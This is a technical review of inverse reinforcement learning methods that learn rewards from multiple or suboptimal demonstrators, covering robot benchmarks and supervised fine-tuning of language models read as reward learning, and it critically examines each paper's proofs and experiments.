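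Each demonstrator adds one constraint, and the joint set contains only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Adding a demonstrator can therefore remove rewards from the set but never add any. A reward is removed exactly when the new demonstrator's shortfall under it exceeds the declared limit.

For example, suppose each trip consists of a single choice at one of three equally likely junctions, where one turn leads to a clear road and the other to a traffic jam. The true reward is 1/3 for each clear turn and 0 for each jam. Each of three drivers knows the clear turn at two junctions and turns into the jam at the third, which is different for each driver. Each driver loses 1/3 on a third of trips, an average shortfall of 1/9 per trip. The table also covers drivers who each know only one junction, and compares the true reward with a reversed one that gives 1/3 for each jam and 0 for each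 clear turn.

| Junctions each driver knows | Shortfall under the true reward, declared as ε | Shortfall under the reversed reward | Do the constraints exclude the reversed reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1/9 | 2/9 | Yes |
| One | 2/9 | 1/9 | No |

In both rows, the drivers together try every turn at every junction, and the declared shortfalls are exact. The reversed reward remains possible in the second row because drivers who usually end up in jams score better when jams are rewarded.

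### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how wrong the remaining rewards can be. Both bound the optimal policy's shortfall under the worst of these rewards.

One theorem is useful when some demonstrator, or a weighted mixture of demonstrators, behaves almost optimally. It limits the optimal policy's shortfall to ε plus the total difference between that policy's occupancy measure and the demonstrator's or mixture's. Since no reward exceeds 1, changing an occupancy measure can't change the return by more than this difference. For a demonstrator who spends 2% of the time on the wrong pairs, the total difference is 0.04. For the drivers who know two junctions, however, the limit is 2/3 + 1/9, or 0.78, which isn't useful because no reward in the example can give the optimal policy a shortfall above 1/3.

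The other theorem doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. For every reward under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, it in effect requires some demonstrator k to do worse than the optimal policy by more than ε_k − δ. The two gaps add up to a shortfall above ε_k for demonstrator k, so the constraint excludes the reward. The optimal policy's shortfall is therefore at most δ under all the rewards that remain.

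The paper calls this a requirement for sufficient coverage, but recording every pair is not enough to meet it. In the second row of the table, the optimal driver does worse than all three demonstrators under the reversed reward, so none of them can reveal the error.

### Cases where other methods fail

Kim and colleagues construct a case with one state and two actions in which fitting a single maximum-entropy reward to everyone's choices gives the wrong result. Suppose one good demonstrator takes the better action 99% of the time and has a declared ε of 0.01, while nine poor demonstrators always take the worse action and have an ε of 1. The better action makes up 9.9% of all choices, so maximum likelihood gives the worse action the higher reward. The good demonstrator's constraint excludes that reward, while the poor demonstrators' constraints exclude no rewards. A maximum-entropy analyst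 can reduce the poor demonstrators' influence by modeling them as more random, but a large enough number of them will still outweigh the good one.

The paper's example for ranking methods, which learn from comparisons between demonstrations, is less convincing. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two usually take a second action, and the fourth always takes a third action. The ranking method is given only three comparisons, in which each of the first three demonstrators beats the fourth. Two of these mostly involve the second action, so that action gets all the reward. However, the ranking method has less information about the best demonstrator. The feasible-set method is given a declared ε of 0 for this demonstrator, but the ranking method is given no comparison between this demonstrator and the middle two. Adding those two comparisons would move all the reward to the best action.

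### Choosing one reward from the set

A reward that is equal for every pair satisfies every constraint. To choose a more useful reward, Kim and colleagues pick a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the demonstrators, such as one that acts at random. They then select the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average return minus the baseline's. Kim and colleagues' 2024 paper used the same approach with a single expert.

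Drivers who know two junctions take the clear turn two thirds of the time, against half for a random driver, so rewarding clear turns raises the contrast. The contrast would be equally high if one junction had all the reward, but the driver who errs at that junction would then fall short by 1/3, well above the declared 1/9. Only the true reward maximises the contrast within the constraints, so the method recovers it exactly.

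For drivers who know one junction, the result depends on the baseline. These drivers take the clear turn less often than a random driver does, so the method selects a reward that favors jams when the baseline is random choice. If the baseline always turns into the jam, the method again recovers the true reward exactly.

The paper suggests two further constraints. An analyst can require unrecorded actions to look worse than the alternatives by a fixed margin. An analyst who knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by some amount can also require the reward to reflect this difference, which excludes the flat reward.

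Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose a reward without a baseline by taking the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the feasible set. Because returns are linear in the reward, the best policy for the average reward also has the lowest average shortfall across that part. Lazzati and Metelli choose bounds that give all expert policies equal weight before any data arrive. Simply keeping every reward between −1 and 1 would give some policies more weight than others.

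The averages, or centroids, then have simple formulas. In each state an optimal expert visits, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, it is log π. Both formulas restate the behaviour, but Lazzati and Metelli give a reason to use them when nothing else is known about the reward. In simulated 10 by 10 grids where the arrow actions reversed direction, the resulting policies favoured the demonstrated actions.

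The formula for an optimal expert also needs little data. If the expert visits 100 states and the rarest appears in 1% of trajectories, about 760 trajectories are enough to get the centroid exactly right with 95% probability. But the method works only for tabular problems and assumes one demonstrator who follows the chosen model. If an analyst treated a driver with a bad habit as optimal, the centroid would assign reward to the habit.

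### Replacing the table with neural networks

For problems too large for a table, Kim and colleagues (2026) train one network for the reward r, with outputs between 0 and 1, and another for the value v. Training minimises

−(R_demo − R_base) + λ₁ · mean over k of h((1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − R_k − ε_k) + λ₂ · mean over recorded pairs of h(r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s))

where h(x) is x² if x is positive and 0 otherwise. R_demo is the demonstrators' average return and R_base is the baseline's, so the first term increases the contrast between them. The second term penalises a reward that makes demonstrator k's shortfall exceed ε_k. The third penalises values that are too low to cover an action's reward and what follows. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

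The linear program rules out any reward that breaks a constraint. Here, a violation only adds to the loss, and because the penalty is squared, small violations add little. Suppose there is one demonstrator, and exceeding the limit by x increases the contrast by x. The loss is then −x + λ₁x², which is lowest at x = 1/(2λ₁). With λ₁ = 1, the value in the language-model test, the demonstrator's shortfall would exceed the limit by 0.5, five times the declared ε of 0.1.

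A larger problem is that the value inequality is checked only on recorded state-action pairs. If nobody in the data brakes at an amber light, the network can give braking there the maximum reward without penalty. The learned v is then no longer an upper bound on the best return, and a demonstrator who seems within ε_k of optimal may be much further away.

When states are continuous and transitions are random, the third term also has to use a single observed next state instead of the average, so lucky outcomes push v too high. Kang and colleagues used a second function to correct for the same substitution.

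The two recovery theorems require every constraint to hold exactly, so they do not apply to the trained networks. The 2024 sample bound would apply to a network that met all of that paper's constraints, but training with penalties does not ensure that a network meets them. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether training converges.

### The grid with portals

The grid experiment used the exact linear program on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which carried an agent from its entrance to a distant exit. An agent could move in four directions or enter a portal. The optimal policy took the best action at every portal, while the demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know and took the best ordinary route.

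In one version, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so later demonstrators were better and the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and repeated the experiment on 20 random maps. The table shows the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward.

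| Demonstrators | Number included | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasingly skilled | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows one portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

None of the specialists is optimal. Adding more of them hardly changed the maximum-entropy result, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal, but the feasible-set method combined what the different specialists knew.

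However, a flat reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The selection step makes flat rewards less likely to be chosen, but the paper does not report how a policy trained on the learned reward performs under the true one. The experiment also measures only the selected reward, whereas the theorems concern the worst reward in the set.

The settings may have put the maximum-entropy method at a disadvantage. Its randomness parameter was fixed at 1 for every demonstrator, and the paper defines rewards as summing to 1 over all pairs. At that setting, such small rewards imply fairly random behaviour, but these demonstrators always made the same choice in the same cell. The paper does not report tuning the parameter.

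### The tool-use test

The language-model test used arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. To work out (8 − 3) × 2, for example, a model should write one line that calls the subtraction tool and another that multiplies the result by 2. Each of five artificial demonstrators could name only one tool. When a question required another tool, the demonstrator wrote the correct numbers but put "unknown" in place of the tool's name.

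Kim and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and added an output that scores responses. They trained it on 2,000 questions and kept 200 for validation. They learned the advantage, which is an action's value minus the value of the best available action, instead of using separate reward and value networks. A demonstrator's shortfall is then minus the average advantage of their actions. This version no longer needs v, but advantages depend on where actions lead, so they do not provide a reward that can be used in a changed environment.

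For each validation question, the researchers compared the model's score for the optimal response with its score for a response containing one wrong tool name. The win rate is the share of questions on which the optimal response scored higher. Over 10 runs, the average win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Averaged over the different numbers of demonstrators, the win rate was 0.702, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy.

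The experiment therefore tests whether the model can recognise a correct response when the alternative has a single error, not whether training on these scores would improve the model's own responses. Kim and colleagues chose this measure partly because the shortfall depends on the scale of the scores.

The appendix shows that the baseline may explain much of the improvement. The feasible-set method contrasted the demonstrators with a response in which every tool name was "unknown", the same mistake every specialist made. The first term of the loss favours correct names over this placeholder even without the constraints on the demonstrators' shortfalls. The maximum-entropy method had no such contrast. The paper does not test the contrast without the constraints, so the results don't show how much the constraints helped.

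In training, the demonstrators' only mistake was the placeholder, but the wrong answers in the test used the name of a real tool in the wrong place. Success therefore required some generalisation, although the pretrained model may already have known which operation a question called for.

Maximum entropy's score is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues attribute it to fitting the pooled data of weak demonstrators. But where addition is correct, those demonstrators write only "add" or "unknown". With all five demonstrators included, a model that matched how often each answer appears should still prefer "add" to "multiply". Ties may have contributed, because the paper's formula counts them as losses. Scoring every answer the same would therefore produce a win rate of 0, not the 0.5 that the paper gives for comparison.

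### Who decides the shortfall?

Both experiments set ε to 0.1 for every demonstrator, and the paper does not test other values. On the grid, even the increasingly skilled demonstrators had the same declared shortfall, so the method had no information about which were better.

Guessing too high or too low does harm. For the drivers who know two junctions, the correct value is 1/9, and declaring 2/9 or more would let the reversed reward back into the set. Declaring one of these drivers perfect would exclude every reward that favours the clear turn at the junction where that driver errs.

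Solving the linear program does not reveal such a mistake. A solution always exists, because the flat reward satisfies the constraints however small the declared shortfalls are. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning ε by starting with a large value and reducing it while monitoring the penalties and the performance on validation data. Measuring that performance requires independent evidence of what good behaviour is, which an analyst with only a driving log may not have.

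The tool-use test provides little evidence about this problem, because the advantages had no fixed scale and all the demonstrators had the same ε. With exact constraints, doubling ε would double every advantage and leave the ranking of responses unchanged. The value of ε would matter more if demonstrators had different declared shortfalls, as a group of real drivers would.

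## Experiments on simulated robots

A simulated robot makes up to 1,000 decisions in an episode, each a vector of joint torques, whereas each answer in Kim and colleagues' language-model test needed at most five tool calls. Small errors can therefore add up over many more steps. Researchers use simulated robots to test neural offline methods because they know the true reward and can measure how much of it a trained policy earns.

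### Errors that optimisation finds

A reward network gives a number for every state and action, including those far from the data. Errors there can harm the policy because training searches for the actions with the highest estimated reward. They would do little harm to a policy that acted at random. If 100 unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, and the policy will learn to take the action with that estimate. A learned dynamics model has the same weakness. If it wrongly predicts that a certain leg angle throws the robot forward very fast, training will tend to find that angle.

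In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the first problem reward extrapolation error. To show how serious it is, they used an existing offline reinforcement learning algorithm, designed to be cautious about its own dynamics model, within ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The combination scored between −525 and 114 in all 12 tests, while the expert data for those tasks scored between 3,600 and 10,700.

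### The robots and their recordings

Most of these tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and four of its robots: Hopper (a single leg), Walker2d (a pair of legs), HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) and Ant (four legs). The state lists positions and velocities, and the action sets the torque at each joint. The true reward increases with forward speed and decreases with large torques. For every robot except HalfCheetah, it also includes a bonus at each step until the robot falls, which ends the episode.

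The recordings usually come from D4RL, which *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark for offline policy learning. In the version Zeng and colleagues used, "medium" data are a million transitions from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" data are everything collected while training a policy to a set level, and "medium-expert" data combine a million medium transitions with a million from an expert.

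The policies that produced these recordings were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Their behaviour therefore follows nearly the same maximum-entropy model that the IRL methods assume, whereas human demonstrators may not.

### IQ-Learn: searching over Q-functions

Maximum-entropy IRL is usually a contest between a reward and a policy. The reward tries to score the expert above the policy, and the policy tries to catch up:

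max over r, min over π: E_E[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

E_E and E_π are averages over the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy, H(π) is the policy's average entropy, and ψ is a penalty on the reward. Each change of reward requires another round of policy training, and this adversarial training is often unstable. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a search for a single Q-function, in four steps.

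1. For a fixed policy, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], so the search can run over Q instead of r.
2. With this reward, the policy's average reward plus its entropy equals E_π[V(s) − γV(s′)]. The values cancel from one step to the next, which leaves (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], where s₀ is the starting state.
3. For a fixed Q, the policy that wins the inner contest is the maximum-entropy policy exp(Q − V), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). The search over policies disappears, and the task is to maximise E_E[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] − ψ.
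4. The cancellation in step 2 works for any policy's occupancy measure, including the expert's. An offline learner can therefore replace (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] with E_E[V(s) − γV(s′)], which needs only expert data.

If ψ is the average squared reward on the expert's data divided by 4α, the γV(s′) terms outside the penalty cancel and the learner minimises

−E_E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E_E[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²]

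Since Q − V equals log π, the first term is the behaviour-cloning loss. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore behaviour cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied reward. Garg and colleagues note that it resembles an earlier regularised form of cloning.

Only the penalty distinguishes between rewards that fit the choices equally well. In the earlier two-state problem, with B's reward still fixed at 0, a very weak penalty would select x = 0.29 and y = −0.58. That reward predicts action a 62% of the time after the destinations are swapped, whereas the other normalisations gave predictions from 20% to 80%. The penalty is therefore also a normalisation, but an unusual one, because it depends on how often the demonstrator takes each action.

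The squared term uses one observed next state, so random transitions would introduce the bias that Kang and colleagues correct with a second function. MuJoCo's transitions are deterministic, so this bias doesn't appear in these experiments. The sum in V is impractical with continuous actions, so IQ-Learn needs a separate policy network, trained as in SAC.

Garg and colleagues ran their offline tests on three much simpler tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They gave each method one to 15 expert trajectories, kept only every fifth or twentieth step, and repeated the runs with 10 seeds. The baselines were behaviour cloning and three imitation or reward-learning methods, ValueDICE, EDM and AVRIL. IQ-Learn did best on all three tasks. With one trajectory, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

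The paper's well-known MuJoCo results come from the online version, which collects new experience in the simulator, so they don't show how well the method learns from recordings alone. With one demonstration, the online version scored 3,546 on Hopper and 5,077 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3,533 and 5,098 for the expert.

In an artificial example where the expert never visits one of three states, behaviour cloning earned 54 out of 100 and IQ-Learn earned 100. The same caution applies, because this was again the online version of IQ-Learn, and a single expert trajectory contains no record of where actions in the unvisited state lead.

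### CLARE: moving reward towards predictable data

CLARE takes a small expert dataset and a second dataset of lower or unknown quality. Its name is short for conservative model-based reward learning, and it works as follows:

1. Train seven networks to predict the next state, each giving a mean and a variance, and keep the best five.
2. For every recorded pair, take the largest predicted variance among the networks as a measure of uncertainty, and compare it with a threshold u.
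3. Take the weight of each expert pair above the threshold and share it equally among all pairs below the threshold, whichever dataset they came from.
4. Improve the policy with SAC on short simulated runs of five steps, each starting from a recorded state.
5. Update the reward network so that it raises the reward of the weighted data and lowers the reward of the pairs the policy visits in the model. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

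Suppose there are 5,000 expert pairs and 5,000 random pairs, and that 4,000 of the expert pairs and 2,000 of the random pairs fall below the threshold. The other 1,000 expert pairs lose their 20% of the weight, and a third of that goes to the 2,000 random pairs. The reward for these random pairs rises because the model predicts them confidently, whether or not they are good.

Yue and colleagues justify the weights with a bound on the policy's shortfall. For rewards between −1 and 1, the expert's average reward exceeds the policy's by at most

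(2γ / (1 − γ)) · (average model error) + 2D(policy, data) + 2D(data, expert)

where D is the total variation distance between occupancy measures, "data" means the recorded expert pairs, and the model error is the same kind of distance between predicted and true next-state distributions. The first term favours pairs that the model predicts well, and the second favours pairs the expert visits. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the first factor is 198. An average model error of 1% then contributes 1.98, when the shortfall can never exceed 2. The proof also assumes finitely many states. With a continuous range of states, a finite sample is usually at the maximum distance of 1 from the true distribution, so the last term alone equals 2. The bound explains the design but guarantees nothing about the robots.

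The main experiment used 10,000 state-action pairs in total and seven seeds. The table shows returns for some of the 12 combinations of robot and data.

| Data | Robot | CLARE | Behaviour cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half expert, half random | Walker2d | 2,874 | 18 | 257 |
| Half expert, half random | HalfCheetah | 1,114 | −87 | 124 |
| Half expert, half medium | Hopper | 2,135 | 947 | 2,050 |
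| Half expert, half medium | HalfCheetah | 4,889 | 2,375 | 2,958 |
| All expert | Hopper | 2,605 | 1,436 | 2,854 |
| All expert | HalfCheetah | 4,975 | 242 | 3,751 |

CLARE had the best score in every setting except Hopper with expert data alone, where IQ-Learn scored highest. On HalfCheetah, CLARE still scored far below the expert data's 10,749. When Yue and colleagues supplied 50,000 medium pairs, CLARE also needed about 50,000 expert pairs to reach expert level on that robot.

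Returns depended heavily on the quality of the second dataset. For HalfCheetah, 5,000 expert pairs alone gave a return of 1,714. Adding 5,000 medium pairs raised this to 4,889, while adding 5,000 random pairs lowered it to 1,114.

The comparison favours CLARE in two ways. First, the clone must have been trained on the random and medium actions as well as the expert's, because its scores differ enormously between the two mixtures even though both contain 5,000 expert pairs. CLARE's training distinguished the expert pairs from the rest, and a sensible user with that information would have cloned only those. Second, Yue and colleagues tried three values of u for each task and kept the one with the highest score, which requires the true reward and a simulator. On Walker2d with expert and random data, raising u from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the return from 2,990 to 1,083, so an offline user who chose the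 wrong value could lose most of the benefit.

### Zeng and colleagues: a conservative world model

Zeng and colleagues separate caution from the reward. They first learn a world model, here an ensemble of networks that predict the next state, and then look for the reward whose best cautious policy makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. The problem has two levels:

Upper level: choose θ to maximise E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

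Lower level: π_θ maximises E_model[Σₜ γᵗ (r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) + entropy of π(· | sₜ))]

Here θ stands for the weights of the reward network, and U is a negative number that grows in size with the model's uncertainty. The upper level averages over the expert's real trajectories, the lower level over trajectories in the model. Under the maximum-entropy equations, log π_θ is r_θ + U plus the discounted next value minus the current value. Along an expert trajectory the values would cancel, as in IQ-Learn, if the model were exact. What remains is a simpler objective:

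E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ (r_θ + U)] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

The approximate likelihood differs from the true likelihood only through the model's errors at state-action pairs the expert visits. Its gradient is easy to estimate. The algorithm computes the gradient of the total reward along an expert trajectory and subtracts the same quantity along a trajectory of the current policy in the model. It alternates between one such reward update and a short stretch of policy training, so it doesn't have to train a policy to completion for each reward.

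For finite problems, Zeng and colleagues prove that the learned reward's log-likelihood is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the transitions are spread over all the pairs the expert visits and number at least

4γ²C²MK ln(M/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

M is the number of state-action pairs the expert visits, K is the number of states it visits, and C combines the proof's constants. For M = K = 100, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the requirement is about 3 billion transitions before multiplying by C². The theorem also assumes that the average over expert trajectories is known exactly, so it covers errors in the world model but not the error from having few demonstrations. The likelihood measures how well the policy fits, so it does not make the reward any less ambiguous.

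The experiments combined D4RL transitions with one, five or ten expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each. Each result is an average over six seeds. Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, which matches the expert's occupancy measure through adversarial training, used only the expert trajectories. The table gives the returns for one and ten trajectories.

| Robot (expert's return) | Expert trajectories | Zeng and colleagues, medium data | Zeng and colleagues, medium-expert data | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE |
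|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (about 3,500) | 1 | 1,751 | 3,366 | 844 | 2,418 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,461 | 3,351 | 3,237 | 3,443 |
| HalfCheetah (about 12,100) | 1 | 7,690 | 10,812 | 2,799 | −176 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 7,706 | 11,276 | 4,936 | 3,249 |
| Walker2d (about 5,300) | 1 | 4,122 | 4,049 | 1,248 | 1,795 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 4,195 | 4,364 | 2,823 | 3,047 |

The method's clearest success is on HalfCheetah with a single demonstration. With medium data, its return was nearly three times that of behavior cloning, and higher than behavior cloning achieved with ten demonstrations. More demonstrations hardly improved the method's return there, which suggests that the world model limited performance. The medium-expert data contain a million unlabeled expert transitions, so in those runs the method had data on many more of the states the expert visits than a single demonstration provides.

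On Hopper, the method often scored lower than the alternatives. With five trajectories and medium data, it scored 2,453, a fifth less than ValueDICE's 3,073, though Zeng and colleagues describe the gaps as small. With ten trajectories, behavior cloning also beat it on both medium and medium-replay data.

CLARE did badly in these tests, with returns of 241 to 841 on HalfCheetah with medium data. Zeng and colleagues argue that a large second dataset makes CLARE imitate that dataset instead of the expert. This explanation is plausible given the weighting in step 3, but it can't be complete, because a policy that imitated the medium data would have earned about 4,700. Poor tuning may have contributed. CLARE's results for five and ten trajectories on HalfCheetah with medium data are identical to two decimal places, including the spread, so they probably don't come from separate runs.

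### How good was the clone?

All these comparisons depend on how well the researchers trained the behaviour-cloning baseline. Three of the papers cloned a Hopper expert from about 10,000 expert transitions, and the experts' returns were all between 3,500 and 3,600. The clone's return was 1,345 in the tests of Garg and colleagues, 1,436 in those of Yue and colleagues and 3,237 in those of Zeng and colleagues. The last figure is higher than CLARE's 2,605 in its expert-only test. The recordings differed, but a baseline that varies this much can affect which method appears to win.

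*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) helps explain the variation. It proves that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the robot's dynamics are stable. The more favourable bound of Foster and colleagues relied on the clone reproducing the expert's choices exactly, which can't be expected when those choices are real-valued torques. The 2025 paper's experiments also show that augmented data and the form of the policy make a real difference. One such form is the diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the choice of optimiser has similar effects. "Behaviour cloning" is therefore a family of methods, and a small network trained with default settings is a weak version of it.

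Newer work gives more weight to behaviour cloning as a baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it as the first baseline in any offline study. *TROFI* (2025), which learns a reward from ranked trajectories, did better than cloning on the MuJoCo tasks, but cloning was still the best method on the harder Adroit tasks, which involve a simulated hand. Replacing TROFI's own reinforcement learning algorithm with IQL lowered the total MuJoCo score from 1,018 to 941, so part of any such result comes from the policy training rather than the reward.

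*BiCQL-ML* (2025) again uses HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, with one or ten expert trajectories, and aims to show that policies trained on its learned rewards outperform earlier imitation methods. Comparing its scores with older ones would prove little. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* reports that the standard papers in offline policy learning differ in ways that make direct comparison difficult, and that nobody actively maintains the original D4RL code any longer.

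The older methods' advantage is most credible when demonstrations are very scarce and other transitions are plentiful, as in the HalfCheetah test with one trajectory. A stronger behavioral cloning policy might narrow the gap, but it still could not use a million transitions without expert labels. With ten or more good trajectories, there is much less reason to learn a reward in order to imitate the expert.

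### Why a high return says little about the reward

On Ant, AVRIL scored between 1,000 and 1,001 in all three of the CLARE paper's data conditions. The standard Ant task gives a bonus of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that never moved would get this score. EDM scored about −3,000, which matches a robot that applies full torque at all eight joints without moving forward. On the mixture of expert and random data, AVRIL outscored behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn. For the robots that can fall, a constant positive reward is enough to train a policy to stay upright, which also raises its score under the true reward.

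The training procedures also pull the policy towards the data, regardless of the learned reward. CLARE adds a cloning term to its policy loss, and the uncertainty penalty of Zeng and colleagues discourages the policy from leaving the region the data covers. If the recorded behaviour is good, staying close to it earns a good return. *TROFI* checks for this effect by running the same policy training with a constant reward and with a random one. Only improvement over those runs is evidence that the learned reward is informative.

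Even such an improvement wouldn't identify the true reward, since using the logarithm of the expert's policy as the reward would also produce expert behaviour in the original simulator. The three older papers therefore each tested the reward more directly.

| Method | Test of the learned reward | Result | What differed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Correlation with the true reward | 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on HalfCheetah, 0.67 on the video game Pong | Nothing |
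| CLARE | Training a new policy online with SAC | Effective, and more stable than training on the true reward | The learner could act in the simulator |
| Zeng and colleagues | Labelling medium-replay data, then offline reinforcement learning | Similar to running the whole method on those data | The recordings |

The correlation of 0.99 on Hopper is between total rewards for whole episodes. Two rewards that favour staying upright will give long episodes high totals and short ones low totals, so their totals can correlate strongly even if the rewards differ on individual actions. Discounted totals also hide shaping, except for its effect at the starting state. The rewards from two other imitation methods reached 0.90 and 0.72 on the same robot. One of these methods, SQIL, simply gives a reward of 1 to expert transitions and 0 to the policy's own.

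The retraining tests by Yue and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues are stronger evidence that a reward is useful. A policy trained from scratch has to get its information from the reward, and the relabelling test shows that the reward works on recordings it was not trained on. But both tests kept the robot and the physics unchanged, and under those conditions every shaped version of the true reward would do equally well.

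None of the three papers retrained a policy under different dynamics. Garg and colleagues changed where the lander starts and where the goal is, and report that IQ-Learn still performed well. But they also state that their recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, so the rewards can't be transferred straightforwardly to a new environment.

A further difficulty with the two conservative methods is that their rewards also reflect gaps in the recordings. CLARE lowers the reward of actions that lead away from well-recorded states, even if the expert would have accepted those actions. In the method of Zeng and colleagues, r + U has to explain the expert's choices. If U is −0.5 at a state-action pair the expert often uses, r must be 0.5 higher there to compensate. Someone who later used r for a heavier robot, with a new world model and a new U, would treat that 0.5 as something the expert wanted.

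## Supervised fine-tuning interpreted as reward learning

The robot methods had to learn a model of how a body responds to each action, and much of their caution was about errors in that model. A language model writing an answer doesn't need to learn such a model, because the only effect of choosing a word is to add it to the text.

### Text generation as a decision process

Writing can be described as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. Sun and van der Schaar use the prompt "The color of the sky" as an example. If the model generates "is" and then "blue", the states are the prompt, the prompt with "is" added, and the whole sentence. A special end token closes the response. The language model is the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next token.

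This transition law is deterministic and known exactly, so a developer can sample any number of new responses and be sure that each is a valid trajectory. This applies only within a single response. In a conversation or a task that uses tools, the next state also includes the reply from the person or tool, which cannot be computed by appending a token.

Sampling from a language model produces new text, but not anyone's opinion of it. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as an MDP without a reward function. They argue that developers must build the reward from data even in mathematics, where a program can check answers against a key.

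"Offline" can mean two things for text. Strictly offline training computes every update from recorded text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behaviour cloning of example responses by a pretrained language model, works this way. Other methods keep the demonstrations fixed but add on-policy sampling, in which the model writes new responses during training and learns from the scores a reward function gives them. This requires no further contact with the demonstrator, but the reward function has to score text that no demonstrator wrote.

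### From cloning to a reward

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that SFT learns a reward as well as a policy. They start from IQ-Learn, whose offline version is behaviour cloning plus a penalty on the size of the implied reward. Without the penalty and with γ = 1, IQ-Learn looks for the Q-function that maximises the average, over the demonstrated responses, of

Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

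where s₀ is the prompt. Because Q − V is log π, each bracket equals log π(aₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). The values cancel along the response, as in IQ-Learn's own derivation. That leaves V(s₀), which the last term removes, and the value after the end token, which is zero because nothing follows. What remains is Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the log-probability of the demonstrated response, which is what SFT maximises.

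A language model computes a number called a logit for every next token, and turns the logits into probabilities with the same formula that turns Q into π. The logits of a model that maximises the SFT objective are therefore a Q-function that solves this inverse problem. The proof assumes that there is no discounting, that each token is appended deterministically, that the value after the end token is zero, and that there is no penalty on the reward. Calling the result the demonstrator's reward also requires assuming that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model.

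The equivalence is correct, but it does not determine a unique reward. Adding 5 to every logit in one state changes no probability, so the SFT loss stays the same. But it raises V in that state by 5, which adds 5 to the reward of the token chosen there if the next state's logits stay fixed, and subtracts 5 from the reward of the previous token. Without the penalty, the objective has the same value for all such rewards.

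Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy's occupancy measure divided by μ, where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the penalty. The theorem requires μ to be positive, but the equivalence with SFT holds only without a penalty, so the theorem does not cover a reward read from an SFT model.

The ambiguity does less harm here than it did for the driver. The rule for appending tokens never changes, and all responses to a prompt start from the same state. Every reward that fits the policy therefore ranks those responses in the same order, and these rewards differ only in how they are divided between tokens.

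### Three tokens and a checkpoint

The simplest token reward is log π. Suppose someone asks what colour the sky is, and the response consists of "It's", "blue" and the end token. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate a fully fine-tuned model and a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved halfway through training.

| Token | Final model | Halfway checkpoint | Log of the final probability | Difference between the logs |
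|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 |
| blue | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| end | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| Total | | | −1.83 | 1.16 |

Suppose the final model ends the response immediately with probability 0.20, and the checkpoint does so with probability 0.30. An empty response then scores log 0.20, or −1.61, which is higher than the correct answer's −1.83. Log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total, and a policy trained to maximise it may learn to write very little.

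Li, Vu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability from the final model's:

r(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

This reward is positive wherever the second half of training made a token more likely. In the example, the correct answer now scores 1.16 and the empty response −0.41.

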